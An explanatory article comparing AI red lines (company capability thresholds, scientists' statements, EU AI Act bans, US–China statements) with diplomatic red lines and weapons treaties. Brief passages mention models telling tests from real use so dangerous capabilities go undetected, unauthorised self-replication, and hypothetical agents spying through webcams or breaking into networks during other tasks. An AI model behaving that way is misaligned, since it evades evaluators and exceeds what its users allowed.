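# Red lines in AI and in diplomacy: company capability thresholds, scientists' statements and state prohibitions

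## What the phrase "red line" covers

A red line is a limit that someone declares in advance, usually with some hint of what will happen if anyone crosses it. The phrase has several meanings in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI). In August 2012 Barack Obama, then US president, applied it to chemical weapons "moving around or being utilized" in Syria, as quoted in ABC News' *President Obama's 'Red Line'* (2013). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used it in *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) for abilities that a future model might have and that would be too risky under the company's existing protections. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (September 2025) asks governments to agree on international prohibitions by the end of 2026.

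Crossing a red line means something different in each case. If Syria crossed Obama's line, another government had done something and Washington had to decide how to respond. If a model crosses Anthropic's, a test has produced a worrying result, and the company is committed to stronger protections or a pause until it has them, even if nobody has done anything wrong. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced such a crossing in September 2026 in *Path to Astra* and strengthened the safeguards for the model's release. If governments adopted the prohibitions that the Global Call seeks, crossing one would break the law.

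Red lines differ in who draws them, what exactly they forbid or are meant to detect, who judges whether a person or system has crossed them, and what happens next. These features vary independently. For example, experts can word a limit carefully even if nobody is in a position to judge whether it has been crossed, and a president can set a vague limit and have an army to enforce it.

### The terms behind AI red lines

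Most AI red lines concern the work of a few companies. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, from writing software to answering questions about chemistry. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) note in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that most of the strongest models come from the United States and China. "Most capable" is too loose for a statute, so California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 uses computing power as a proxy for capability and defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations. That figure helps determine which developers have duties under the law, but it is not a red line because developers are free to exceed it.

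An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, which developers use to judge whether it has reached a threshold. Anthropic described four methods in 2024, and each has a weakness. Question-and-answer sets are quick to run but may be a poor guide to real conditions. Trials that compare people using the model with people using a search engine are more informative about misuse but slow. Automated tasks, where the model acts on its own in a simulated environment, need secure infrastructure and a lot of human checking. Open-ended probing by experts is broader, but other testers cannot easily reproduce it.

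A harder problem for all of these methods is that testers cannot be sure they have found everything a model can do. A better prompt or a little extra training may reveal an ability that the test missed, so a low score is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability than a high score is that it has one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), models have also become better at telling a test from real use, and dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

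Uplift is the extra help a model gives someone attempting a harmful task, compared with what that person could do without it. A model that recites textbook facts about a pathogen may provide no uplift to someone who could find them in a library. An uplift study therefore compares people who have the model with a baseline group, such as people with ordinary internet access. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes how researchers in this area have moved quickly from qualitative demonstrations to randomised controlled trials.

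Whether a model crosses a capability threshold depends heavily on the baseline it is compared with. For one of its weapons thresholds, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests comparing against a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Without a fixed baseline, each new model could be judged harmless because the previous one already gave nearly the same help.

Safeguards are measures that limit misuse, theft or loss of control of a model. The safeguards in Anthropic's policy include classifiers (automated filters that screen the model's inputs and outputs), access controls, rewards for outsiders who find ways round the filters, and security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model). A thief who has the weights can run the model without the filters.

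Chemical and biological weapons appear on almost every list. Eleven of the twelve company safety frameworks that Bengio and colleagues compare name chemical or biological weapons as a risk; Cohere's is the exception. Many use the broader term CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). These weapons are listed partly because of the scale of harm they could cause. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19. Another reason is that a language model, though it cannot supply a laboratory, might supply expertise, and Anthropic regards scarce human expertise as the main barrier to developing such novel weapons.

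There is also a diplomatic reason. States have already banned these weapons, so nobody has to argue from scratch that they are unacceptable. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces the idea of AI red lines partly to the prohibitions on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines, which rest on the claim that some risks call for a ban rather than careful management. But agreement about the weapons does not settle how much help an AI system may give with them. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight co-authors list advice on weapons of mass destruction as a possible red line but concede that it is difficult to define, because what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intent and prior knowledge.

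### Five kinds of line

A **company threshold** is a level of dangerous capability, set by an AI developer, at which the developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards or a halt. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. These thresholds are conditional, so a developer with good enough safeguards may continue past them. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, developers promised to set out the points at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated" (quoted in Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*).

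A **scientists' line** is a non-binding limit that experts propose in a signed statement. The standard example is the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which came out of a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing. The Global Call is also non-binding, although its signatories include former heads of state as well as scientists. Its organisers ask governments to draw the lines and do not endorse a particular list.

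A **state threat** is a government's warning that a named act by another party will bring a response. Obama's remark is an example. The government itself decides whether the act has occurred and how to respond, and it may leave either point vague.

A **state prohibition** is a ban that states adopt by treaty or law, binding on those it covers. The Chemical Weapons Convention is one, and the European Union's AI Act contains several more. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Red Line Challenge* counts the Act's bans on social scoring and on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools as red lines. Much official writing about AI is not binding. Across the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions were in binding law.

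A **contractual use limit** is a clause in a company's terms or contracts that forbids a particular use, including by governments. Unlike a company threshold, it restricts the customer. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cites Anthropic's refusal in early 2026 to drop limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a contract with the US Department of War.

| Kind of line | Who draws it | What it forbids or watches for | Who judges a crossing | What follows |
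|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company threshold | An AI developer | A level of dangerous capability in its own models | The developer, largely from its own evaluations | Stronger safeguards, or a halt until they are ready |
| Scientists' line | Experts who sign a statement | Things no AI system should do or be able to do | Nobody with authority | Nothing automatic; at most, pressure on governments and companies |
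| State threat | One government | A named act by another party | The government that made the threat | Whatever response that government chooses |
| State prohibition | States, by treaty or law | Mostly acts, sometimes systems or objects | Courts, regulators or a treaty body | Penalties or other measures under the law or treaty |
| Contractual use limit | A company, in its terms or contracts | Certain uses by its customers | The company, then a court if the customer disputes it | Loss of access, or a legal dispute |

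A presidential warning and a company's test threshold differ greatly in content, but in both cases whoever drew the line also judges whether it has been crossed. At OpenAI, a group of the company's own leaders oversees the *Preparedness Framework*, the document that sets its thresholds, and recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Developers often rely on private, in-house tests, and Anterola and colleagues argue that this makes it hard for third parties to tell whether a model has reached a threshold. Outsiders still need ways to verify that a developer is keeping a rule. Laws such as the EU's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 increasingly require developers to have safety frameworks, but a duty to publish a framework falls well short of having an outsider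 judge whether the developer has crossed a line.

### Capability, behaviour and use

A red line can apply to what a system can do (capability), what it does (behaviour), or what people do with it (use). In hacking, for example, a model that could find unknown flaws in well-defended networks has a capability, even if it is never released. If the model breaks into a company's network during some other task, that is a behaviour, whether or not anyone asked for it. If a criminal uses the model to attack a hospital's network, that is a use.

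The World Economic Forum essay distinguishes use from behaviour with an example about cameras. The EU's AI Act restricts how people may use AI for video surveillance. An AI agent, a system that takes actions on a user's behalf, should not spy through webcams on its own initiative, even when spying would help it fulfil a legitimate request. According to the essay, rules on use would work like other rules on human conduct, mostly through penalties after the event. For behaviour, regulators could add design requirements that a developer must meet before release.

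Red lines based on capability allow the earliest action, because training largely determines what a model can do, and every product built on the model inherits those capabilities. A developer can test for them before anybody has been hurt or has broken a rule. Governments have mostly restricted use instead. In the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, prohibitions address what an actor does with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do, and they conclude that enforcement has to wait for harm. Their sample leaves out the United States and China. The countries it covers mostly regulate models built elsewhere, and may focus on use because that is what they can control.

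Drawing a red line at a capability allows early action, but a capability is only a proxy for the harm people fear. One of the AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the underlying risk. Developers have settled this trade-off differently. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyberattacks, as Anterola and colleagues read it, depends on what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much additional harm one should expect from it, so a model could meet the first without meeting the second.

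People who write about red lines often don't distinguish capability from behaviour. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* explain behaviours as "what the AI systems can do", which is a definition of capability, and one of their examples would ban the development of systems "capable of replicating" themselves without human authorisation. The IDAIS statement, written by scientists in Beijing, also restricts capability, saying that no AI system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses. The corresponding entry in the World Economic Forum list forbids the act of breaking in. A model that could carry out such an attack but never did would therefore violate the IDAIS rule but comply with the Forum's.

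## Lines drawn by states: threats and prohibitions

Governments had to choose between forbidding a capability and forbidding an act long before anyone proposed red lines for AI. In 2012 the Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu drew a red line for Iran at a capability, a stock of enriched uranium, and backed it with a threat of force. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 was a treaty that banned only an act, the use of poison gas in war, and left states free to own the gas.

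### How a threat is meant to deter

Guzansky (2013), in *Thin Red Lines*, describes a state's red line as a tripwire. The explicit or implied warning is meant to convince an adversary planning to cross the line that the consequences would be too severe.

A threat can deter an adversary who thinks it is probably a bluff, as long as the punishment would be heavy. Suppose the adversary would gain *g* from the act if nobody responded and lose *l* if the threatening state retaliated, and suppose it puts the chance of retaliation at *p*. Its expected gain from going ahead is (1 − *p*)*g* − *pl*, which is negative whenever *p* is greater than *g*/(*g* + *l*). If the loss would be four times the gain, the adversary can expect to lose on average when it puts the chance of retaliation above 20 per cent.

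An adversary that expects to be attacked whatever it does has no reason to hold back. Thomas Schelling, the economist whose *Arms and Influence* (1966) shaped the subject, therefore held that a deterrent threat must come with an assurance, usually unspoken, that the threatening state will not strike if the other side complies.

The adversary also has to know where the line is. Schelling thought that enemies could settle on a limit without negotiating, even during a war, if it was conspicuous enough for both to recognize. A river, a border or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons might do. His best example, in a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, is poison gas. "No gas" is a simple rule, while "some gas" raises questions of how much, where and in what circumstances. Armies could have allowed gas only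 against soldiers, or only for defending forces, but each side would have had to guess which of these rules the other had in mind.

A threat must also be credible. Retaliation hurts the state that carries it out, and once the adversary has acted, a leader may well prefer to do nothing. Reiter's *Introduction* (2025) to a book on American commitments traces the standard answer to Schelling, who argued that states can tie their own hands so that backing down becomes very damaging or impossible. Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes tying hands from sinking costs. Leaders tie their hands when they make a threat in public, because voters and political rivals will punish them for failing to follow through, a penalty Fearon calls audience costs. Leaders sink costs when they do something expensive in advance, such as mobilising troops, and cannot recover the money whatever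 happens next.

Let *w* be what responding is worth to a leader, which is negative if the losses from fighting would exceed the value of what is at stake. A leader who has said nothing will respond only if *w* is above zero. A leader who has made a public threat, and would incur an audience cost *a* for backing down, will respond if *w* is above −*a*. The threat therefore makes some reluctant leaders willing to fight, which gives the adversary a reason to believe them but also makes public lines dangerous. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, although they run a greater risk of war. They also never bluff, which is hard to reconcile with what happened over Syria.

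Political scientists disagree about how much audiences punish empty threats. In survey experiments for *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), Michael Tomz found that Americans disapproved more of a president who made a threat and backed down than of one who had stayed out from the start. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard studied real crises in *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011) and concluded that leaders seldom make threats clear enough to commit themselves to acting, and that the public cares more about whether a policy is sensible than whether it is consistent. If they are right, the disapproval Tomz found is real, but leaders mostly avoid provoking it.

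Troops may uphold a red line better than speeches do. World Politics Review's *Without Consensus, U.S. Red Lines Can't Force Action* calls Cold War Berlin and the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas the most famous red lines of recent history, and credits the American forces stationed there with making them hold. Washington had already decided to fight for these places. An attack would have killed Americans on the first day, so no president would have had to consider whether to honour an old warning.

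### Getting round a line

Dan Altman, a political scientist, thinks that an adversary facing a red line usually looks for a third option besides crossing it or staying back. Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, treats a crisis as a contest between a state that wants to take something without asking, which is called a fait accompli, and an opponent that sets red lines to stop it. Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, explains the fait accompli with a robbery. An armed robber can shoot a man and take his wallet, or threaten him until he hands it over. The robber can also snatch the wallet and bet that the owner will not attack to get it back, which requires no credible threat.

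Altman developed the argument in the article *Advancing without Attacking* (2018), which ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, contrasts with the established view that states win crises by signalling resolve. States look instead for weaknesses in the other side's line, and Altman identifies four:

- The line is arbitrary, with nothing conspicuous to mark the place.
- It is imprecise, so that the two sides can disagree about whether an act counts.
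- It is unverifiable, because the state that drew it cannot tell whether anyone has crossed it.
- It is incomplete, leaving open another route to the same end.

Both sides did this in the Berlin Blockade of 1948–49, one of Altman's two main cases. The Soviet Union closed the roads, railways and canals into West Berlin without attacking the Western garrisons there. The Western powers then supplied the city by air, which the Soviet Union could have stopped only by shooting down unarmed planes. Neither side wanted to fire first, so each kept looking for a move that the other could stop only by firing.

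Altman also collected every land grab since 1918 and found that two-thirds of them targeted a grey area, such as an ambiguous border or an island between two countries. States seized islands 36 times in that period, and only the Falklands seizure led to war. These figures fit the theory well but do not prove it, because states may leave a place in a grey area because they care less about it. In that case, it would be a low-risk target even with a clear line around it.

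An aggressor can also take a little at a time, repeatedly. *Salami Tactics* (2021) lists the conditions that make this attractive, including the risk of damaging retaliation, gains that are easy to seize, little chance that the victim will reverse them, and the prospect of more to take. Although the idea is familiar, Altman's data contain only a handful of cases since 1918 in which one state repeatedly took territory from another in peacetime.

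A government could respond by defining its line more exactly, but Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, warns that the target of an explicit line knows that it can "snuggle up" to it. An explicit line can also force the government that drew it to act mainly to protect its own credibility. Tertrais (2018), in *Syria*, takes up the same criticism, that a line at chemical weapons can look like permission to kill people by other means. He still regards red lines as indispensable. He thinks that the Syrian government would probably have used far more sarin, a nerve agent, if Western states had not mobilised against it, which may be true but is hard to check.

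A vague line, by contrast, lets an adversary find out where it is by taking small steps that are each easy to excuse. Some strategists still prefer vagueness. A commentary in The Hill praises US President Dwight Eisenhower for deterring attacks on Taiwan and West Berlin in the 1950s without specifying how the US would respond to particular acts. Berlin is therefore cited as evidence for both firm lines and ambiguity.

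Both readings can be right, because a threat consists of a demand and a consequence, and a government can be clear about one and vague about the other. Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty has a fairly clear trigger, an armed attack on a member, but each ally then takes "such action as it deems necessary", which leaves the response almost entirely open. Threats of economic sanctions follow a similar pattern. In the dataset described in *The Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions* (Morgan, Bapat and Krustev, 2009), 74 per cent of threats were specific about the demand and only 47 per cent about the consequence, and threats with specific demands succeeded more often. Tertrais, who examined red lines in *The Diplomacy of "Red Lines"* (2016), has advised governments against being vague about both at once. On this evidence, a clear demand with a loosely stated consequence seems the best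 compromise, but it relies on the adversary expecting a severe response.

Netanyahu's 2012 line had a very clear demand. Lebovic describes three places a government might draw a line for a suspected nuclear programme. A nuclear test is unmistakable, but by then the country may have hidden enough material for several bombs. A breach of treaty obligations comes much earlier but is weak evidence of what the government intends. Netanyahu chose a point between them, when Iran would have enough medium-enriched uranium to make one bomb after further enrichment. Robinson, Diehl and Pack (2014), in *Crossing the Red Line*, class this as a line drawn in anticipation of future behaviour, since Iran had not yet reached it.

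Iran kept its stock below the limit, but Lebovic points out that adding centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) to produce low-enriched uranium was just as much of a threat. Iran had gone from a couple of hundred centrifuges to almost 20,000 in about twelve years. In Altman's terms, the line was precise and verifiable but incomplete. The line also did not last. Iran began enriching to 60 per cent in 2021, well beyond the 20 per cent material that had worried Netanyahu, and Israel did not bomb Iran's nuclear sites until June 2025.

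That delay lends some support to Gould-Davies's argument in *Putin Has No Red Lines* that "red line" is a bad metaphor because it implies that a state has a defined limit to what it will accept. What a government will fight over may depend on its strength, its allies and its other worries at the time, as well as on any threat it made years earlier.

A threat still has advantages over a treaty. One government can issue it quickly, without anyone's consent, against an adversary that would never sign an agreement. But the threat lasts only as long as that government cares about it, and it may be unlawful. The United Nations Charter forbids states to threaten or use force, except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority.

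### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Geneva Protocol's prohibition depended heavily on threats. Many states joined on the condition that they could reply in kind if an enemy used gas first. In Schelling's view, the Protocol gave both sides in the Second World War an agreement they could keep if they chose, and the fear of retaliation made them choose to keep it. He did not think the Protocol alone explained why the European armies refrained from using gas.

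The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, removed the right to answer a chemical attack in kind. Under Article I, each member promises "never under any circumstances" to use chemical weapons. The Convention also covers the capability, by forbidding members to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep or transfer the weapons. Members may not prepare militarily to use them, or help or encourage anyone else to do anything the Convention prohibits. They must destroy their existing stocks and production plants, and may not use riot-control agents such as tear gas as a method of warfare.

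The hard part was defining a chemical weapon, because many toxic chemicals have ordinary uses and a list of banned substances would go out of date whenever a chemist invented a new one. The drafters therefore based the definition on purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine, research or protection against chemical attack, and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. The second condition matters because inspectors cannot observe intent directly and need physical evidence, such as the amount of a chemical in storage.

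Chlorine, for example, is a common water treatment chemical that the Convention does not list for special control, but it becomes a chemical weapon when an army drops it on people. The law is clear on this, but proving that chlorine was used is harder. Tertrais notes that some symptoms of chlorine exposure resemble the effects of an ordinary explosion, so investigators find it more difficult to be certain about chlorine than about sarin.

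The Convention binds states, but Article VII requires each state to apply the prohibitions to people and companies through its own criminal law, including to its citizens abroad. In Britain the maximum sentence is life imprisonment. A purpose test can make a criminal law very broad. In the United States, prosecutors used the implementing statute against Carol Anne Bond, who had spread toxic chemicals on a rival's door knob, car door and mailbox, causing a minor burn on the rival's thumb. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in *Bond v. United States* (2014), finding that Congress had not meant the statute to cover such a local assault.

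Members enforce the ban on one another through the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). How closely its inspectors monitor a chemical depends on which of three lists, called schedules, it is on. The strictest schedule covers substances with hardly any peaceful use, such as sarin, and a state may hold no more than a tonne of these in total. States declare the relevant plants, and inspectors visit to check the declarations. Any member may also demand a challenge inspection at any site in another member's territory. The accused state cannot refuse, and the OPCW's Executive Council can block the visit only by a three-quarters vote within twelve hours. No member requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years, perhaps because one that found nothing would embarrass the accuser.

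The provisions for responding to a breach are weaker than those for detecting one. The Executive Council can ask a state to correct the breach by a deadline. If the state does not, the members together can suspend its rights in the organisation, and if the breach could cause serious damage, they can recommend collective measures, which might include sanctions. In the gravest cases they refer the matter to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council, where Russia, China, the United States, Britain and France each have a veto. No article commits anyone to military action, so a government that wants a guaranteed response to a chemical attack still has to threaten one itself.

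Even so, the record is the best argument for this kind of line. The Convention has 193 members, and in July 2023 the OPCW confirmed that they had destroyed all their declared stocks, more than 72,000 tonnes. No state threat has disarmed nearly as many countries. The confirmation covered only declared stocks, however, and Syria went on using chemical weapons after joining in 2013.

### The biological ban and its missing inspectors

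The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has a similar central rule. Members may not develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, and they must also apply the ban at home. But the Convention has no inspectorate and no equivalent of the OPCW, only a support unit with a few staff. Members send each other voluntary reports on their laboratories and can call a meeting if they suspect a violation. A state that believes another is cheating can also complain to the Security Council, but the accused state might have a veto there.

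The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention, then employed tens of thousands of people in a secret programme that violated it. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant at Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Moscow did not admit to the programme until 1992. From 1995 the treaty's members negotiated an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of American defence laboratories and drug companies.

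The objection is partly valid. A chemical arsenal is bulky, whereas a germ programme can start from a vial and uses much of the same equipment as vaccine research, so inspectors would probably have missed some activity. Without inspectors, though, outsiders had to rely on defectors and spies to learn about a programme the size of an industry.

### What states have already prohibited in AI

Several governments and international bodies have agreed to limits on AI itself. These limits vary widely in legal force, and campaigners for new red lines often cite them as precedents.

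| Measure | What it restricts | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, banned practices (from February 2025) | Eight practices, including social scoring | Binding law, with fines |
| Amendment to the EU AI Act (from 2 December 2026) | AI "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material | Binding law |
| UNESCO recommendation (2021) | Social scoring and mass surveillance | Not binding |
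| US–China statement (November 2024) | Giving AI the decision to use nuclear weapons | Political statement, not binding |
| US–China talks in Shenzhen (November 2026) | Military decisions without human involvement, by the American account | No published text of that agreement |
| Geneva decision on autonomous weapons (November 2026) | Nothing yet | Agreement to draft rules |

Only the European bans are law. Besides social scoring, the original eight cover AI that manipulates people, or exploits their age, disability or poverty, in ways likely to cause serious harm. Companies may not build face-recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately, or use AI to read emotions at work or school except for medical or safety reasons. Nobody may use AI to predict from a personality profile alone that a person will commit a crime, or to infer traits such as race or political opinions from a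 person's body. Police may not use live facial recognition in public places, except for purposes such as searching for a missing person or preventing an imminent terrorist attack.

A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities impose the fines, so the developer does not decide whether it has broken the rules.

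The AI Act's newest ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It covers apps that make sexual images of real people without their consent, and AI-generated images of child abuse. Lawmakers added it through the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

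These bans mostly protect individuals from particular uses of AI, and none of them limits how dangerous a model's abilities may be. The AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so an EU country could deploy an autonomous weapon without breaking it, although a company in the same country could not sell software that reads employees' emotions.

UNESCO's 2021 *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* says only that AI systems "should not" be used for social scoring or mass surveillance, and as a recommendation it creates no legal duty. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* lists both uses among its example prohibitions and notes that all 193 UNESCO member states adopted the principle. The United States was not a member at the time.

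The same list overstates what the United States and China have agreed on. It says they have already banned delegating nuclear launch authority, "or critical command-and-control decisions", to AI. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed only the need for humans to keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That leaves out the systems that detect an incoming attack and advise the people who decide, where an AI error might do just as much harm. The two presidents set up no way to check compliance and named no consequence for a breach. It still mattered that two rivals publicly stated the same limit. Like Schelling's "no gas", "a human decides" is a limit both sides can understand without a long negotiation.

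Donald Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account referred to keeping AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. That would be a much broader limit than the one from Lima, but it appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026). Without a published text, it is unclear whether "involved" means approving each strike or only switching the system on.

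Governments had also held talks in Geneva for 13 years on weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to start developing international rules, The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to produce a text, and governments left open whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

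The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus, so either country could block a ban. In 1995 the members did prohibit lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently, before any army had used them widely. Those lasers were a narrow class of weapon that few armies much wanted, so they were easier to give up than autonomous weapons are likely to be.

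## Lines drawn by AI companies: capability thresholds

Netanyahu drew his line for another government, whereas an AI company that sets a capability threshold restricts itself. It promises that if a model reaches capability X, the company will have safeguards Y in place before training the model further or releasing it. People who disagree about when dangerous models will arrive can all accept such a promise, because it requires little of the company until a test gives some reason to worry.

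Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The policies use different terms, but all three follow roughly the same steps, from describing how a disaster might happen to deciding on safeguards.

### From a feared disaster to a safeguard

A company begins with a threat model, an account of who might use an AI system to cause a disaster, and how. OpenAI fully tracks a danger only if it meets five conditions. There must be a plausible route from the model to the harm, and some way to measure the relevant ability. The harm must be severe, which for OpenAI means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be a harm that people could not already have caused with the tools of about 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI judges that biological and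 chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research meet all five conditions. Nuclear and radiological weapons are on a secondary list for further study.

The company then turns the threat model into a threshold. A usable threshold specifies a user, a task and a baseline. OpenAI's lower biological and chemical threshold, for example, specifies a user with basic technical training, the task of creating a known threat, and a baseline of unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.

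Testers have to find out whether a model has reached the threshold without letting anyone make a weapon, so they rely on proxies such as exam questions and harmless laboratory tasks. A model can also become dangerous between tests. To guard against this, Anthropic's early policy called for testing whenever effective compute (a measure that counts better algorithms as extra computing power) had grown fourfold. The company aimed for tests that would give warning at one-sixth of the dangerous level of effective compute. If a model passed at an effective compute of *C*, the dangerous level should be at least 6*C*, and the next test would come at 4*C*, leaving a margin of at least a factor of 1.5.

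Anthropic (2026) records in its policy change log that its tests in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish the sixfold margin, and that it had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. The company dropped the requirement in October 2024, explaining that the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise figure.

Executives make the decision. OpenAI's leadership can reject the advice of the internal group that recommends safeguards, and a board committee provides oversight. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough.

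When a model reaches OpenAI's "High" capability level, the company requires protection against theft during development and protection against misuse before release to outsiders. Crossing the threshold can therefore cost the company money even if the model never goes on sale.

### "Red Line Capabilities"

In its May 2024 post on red lines, Anthropic committed to identifying and publishing the "Red Line Capabilities" that its existing protections could not handle. It would test for these capabilities and treat a model as having them unless it could show otherwise. It would also develop stronger protections, called the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard, and "pause training or deployment if necessary" until it could apply those protections.

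Anthropic's position was that nobody should build a model with these abilities using only the security and filters the company had in 2024. It did not rule out building one with stronger protections. In the same post, Anthropic committed to publishing a new set of Red Line Capabilities before starting any work that needed ASL-3. ASL-3 would be too weak for these new capabilities, and an ASL-4 standard would be necessary. Anthropic thus planned from the start to move on to the next line, whereas a government that answered a chemical attack by announcing its next red line would look as if it had backed down.

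In October 2024, version 2.0 of the policy replaced the phrase with "Capability Thresholds" and paired each threshold with "Required Safeguards". The new terms fit the promise better because a threshold is something one expects to cross.

In the same revision, Anthropic removed one of its lines. It had treated the ability to replicate and adapt autonomously as a trigger for stronger safeguards. Version 2.0 reduced it to a "checkpoint", which would lead only to more testing and faster preparation. The company had come to think that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not justify ASL-3. The organisers of the Global Call still give unauthorised self-replication as an example of what governments should prohibit.

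### Three companies' thresholds for chemical and biological weapons

Some requirements below use security levels defined by the research institute RAND. Level 2 should stop most opportunistic attacks by professionals, and Level 4 should stop most ordinary operations by the states best at hacking. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

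| Company and level | Capability | What the text requires |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | Significant help for people with "basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and deploy, weapons with catastrophic potential | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A substitute for "scarce human expertise", so that a well-resourced team no longer needs a world-leading specialist | Protections of ASL-3 strength over a wider range of uses, and advice to policymakers on the most worrying threats |
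| OpenAI, High | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices creating known threats | Security controls at OpenAI's High standard, and misuse safeguards at that standard before external release |
| OpenAI, Critical | Enabling an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or completing the whole production cycle for a biological threat without human intervention | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard |
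| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 (September 2025 version) | Uplift to actors with low to medium resources that adds to expected harm on a severe scale | A safety case that the company's governance body accepts before release, and security at about RAND level 2 |

At the lower level, the companies describe similar people. Anthropic gives the example of someone with an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, and OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Google DeepMind considers a somewhat wider range of attackers.

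None of the three texts specifies how much help is too much. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI's High threshold could mean enabling 0.01 per cent of novices or all of them. Among a million people with a suitable background, either 100 or all million would be newly able to make a weapon. Because biological weapons could do more damage, OpenAI also gives biological tests priority and uses their results as indicators for chemical weapons. That is a sensible use of testers' time, but it makes the chemical part of the threshold rather nominal.

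At the upper level, OpenAI promises to halt development, but only until it has specified adequate safeguards, and it writes that specification itself. Anthropic makes no such promise. It recommends that all developers of models in its "novel weapons" category have security roughly at RAND's level 4, but it does not promise to meet that standard alone. Its own plan for the category commits it only to protections of ASL-3 strength covering more uses.

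### "Intolerable" risk and yellow lines

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to define the point at which severe risks would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that point. This is as close as the industry has come to a common red line. The signatories included the leading American companies and Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer.

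The companies made the same form of promise, but each would choose its own thresholds, which it could define by capability, estimated risk, the safeguards in place or where it meant to deploy the model. "Intolerable" is therefore less absolute than it sounds. Two companies could build the same model, and one could judge the risk intolerable while the other accepted it, without either breaking its promise.

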